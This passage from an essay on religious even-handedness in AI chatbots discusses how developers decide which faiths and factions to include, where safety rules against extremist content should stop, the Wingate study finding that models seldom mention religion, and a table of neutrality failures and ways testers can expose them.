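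But size isn't the only factor, and a developer could choose whichever factor gives the result she wants. She might include the tiny Zahiri school because of its history and leave out the far more numerous Ahmadis because other Muslims don't recognise them. Each reason may be reasonable by itself, but to be even-handed she would have to consider size, history and recognition for both groups and explain why recognition should outweigh size in the Ahmadis' case.

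A developer has good reason to stop her model from writing recruitment material for Islamic State, because the group might kill people. That reason would apply to a violent group of any religion or none, and it has no bearing on whether the group's members are Muslims. If the model also tells users that Islamic State has nothing to do with Islam, it is judging who belongs to the tradition, which it didn't need to do to keep people safe.

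In 2014, Al-Azhar condemned Islamic State's violence but declined to declare the group's members unbelievers, because it opposes takfir. A chatbot could likewise tell users that the group's members consider themselves Muslims and that leading Sunni and Shi'i authorities condemn what they do. That answer would also avoid suggesting that the group speaks for other Muslims. In a general answer about Islamic teaching, the developer could leave the group out and say publicly that she did so for safety.

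Mushkani would allow designers to exclude claims that deny other people equal standing, erase their legal rights or enable targeted harm. The equal-standing condition is too broad for disputes over religious boundaries. An Orthodox rabbi who rejects a Masorti conversion denies the convert equal standing as a Jew, and a Sunni who says that Ahmadis are not Muslims does something similar. If a developer excluded everyone who denies that others belong, only inclusive factions would remain.

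A narrower rule would restrict only help with harming people. The model could report that most Sunni and Shi'i authorities do not regard Ahmadis as Muslims, but refuse to write a sermon urging people to attack them. The second version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a roughly similar rule against contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. Such a rule is harder to apply where calling someone an unbeliever can get him killed. There, a developer might also have the model refuse to write a sermon that names a neighbour as an apostate, even if the sermon doesn't mention violence.

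### Failures that a claim of neutrality can hide

Wingate and colleagues regard a model's silence about religion as a possible bias, although a developer could call it neutral because it treats all religions alike. They asked 27 models 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty, and checked whether the answers mentioned religion. According to Axios, Americans expected religion to be mentioned 45–59% of the time, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it 5–16% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the 150 with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343.

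The model's silence on religion resembles Carens's example of moving the day off from Sunday to Wednesday. It favours no religion over another, but believers lose something they value. Unlike in Carens's example, some people may gain, since many users don't want unsolicited religious advice. An even-handed developer would have to weigh both groups' wishes, perhaps by having the model offer a religious perspective in one sentence and letting the user decide whether to pursue it.

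The table gives other failures that a developer could overlook while believing that her model was neutral.

| Failure | Why the model may seem neutral | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It warns converts about the costs of one religion but not about similar costs elsewhere | Each warning is true | Asking the same question about every religion |
| It notes that others dispute Latter-day Saints' membership but never does so for Witnesses | Each note is true | Comparing groups in similar positions |
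| It favours a faction on one topic and disfavours it on another | The average is balanced | Comparing answers topic by topic |
| It never gives a Ja'fari ruling | The four schools in the test get equal shares | Publishing the list of schools |
| A safety rule also removes a strict but peaceful faction | The rule applies to everyone | Publishing the reason and allowing appeals |

A tester checking for even-handedness can find the first three failures by comparing a model's answers. She can find the other two that way only if she already has the missing group in mind. Disclosure gives that group, or anyone who knows of it, a chance to notice the omission.

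Both methods still depend on someone checking for bias. Wingate recalls that early language models were badly antisemitic and hostile to Muslims, and that companies largely corrected this after researchers exposed it. He guesses that nobody had ever checked how the models treated Jehovah's Witnesses.
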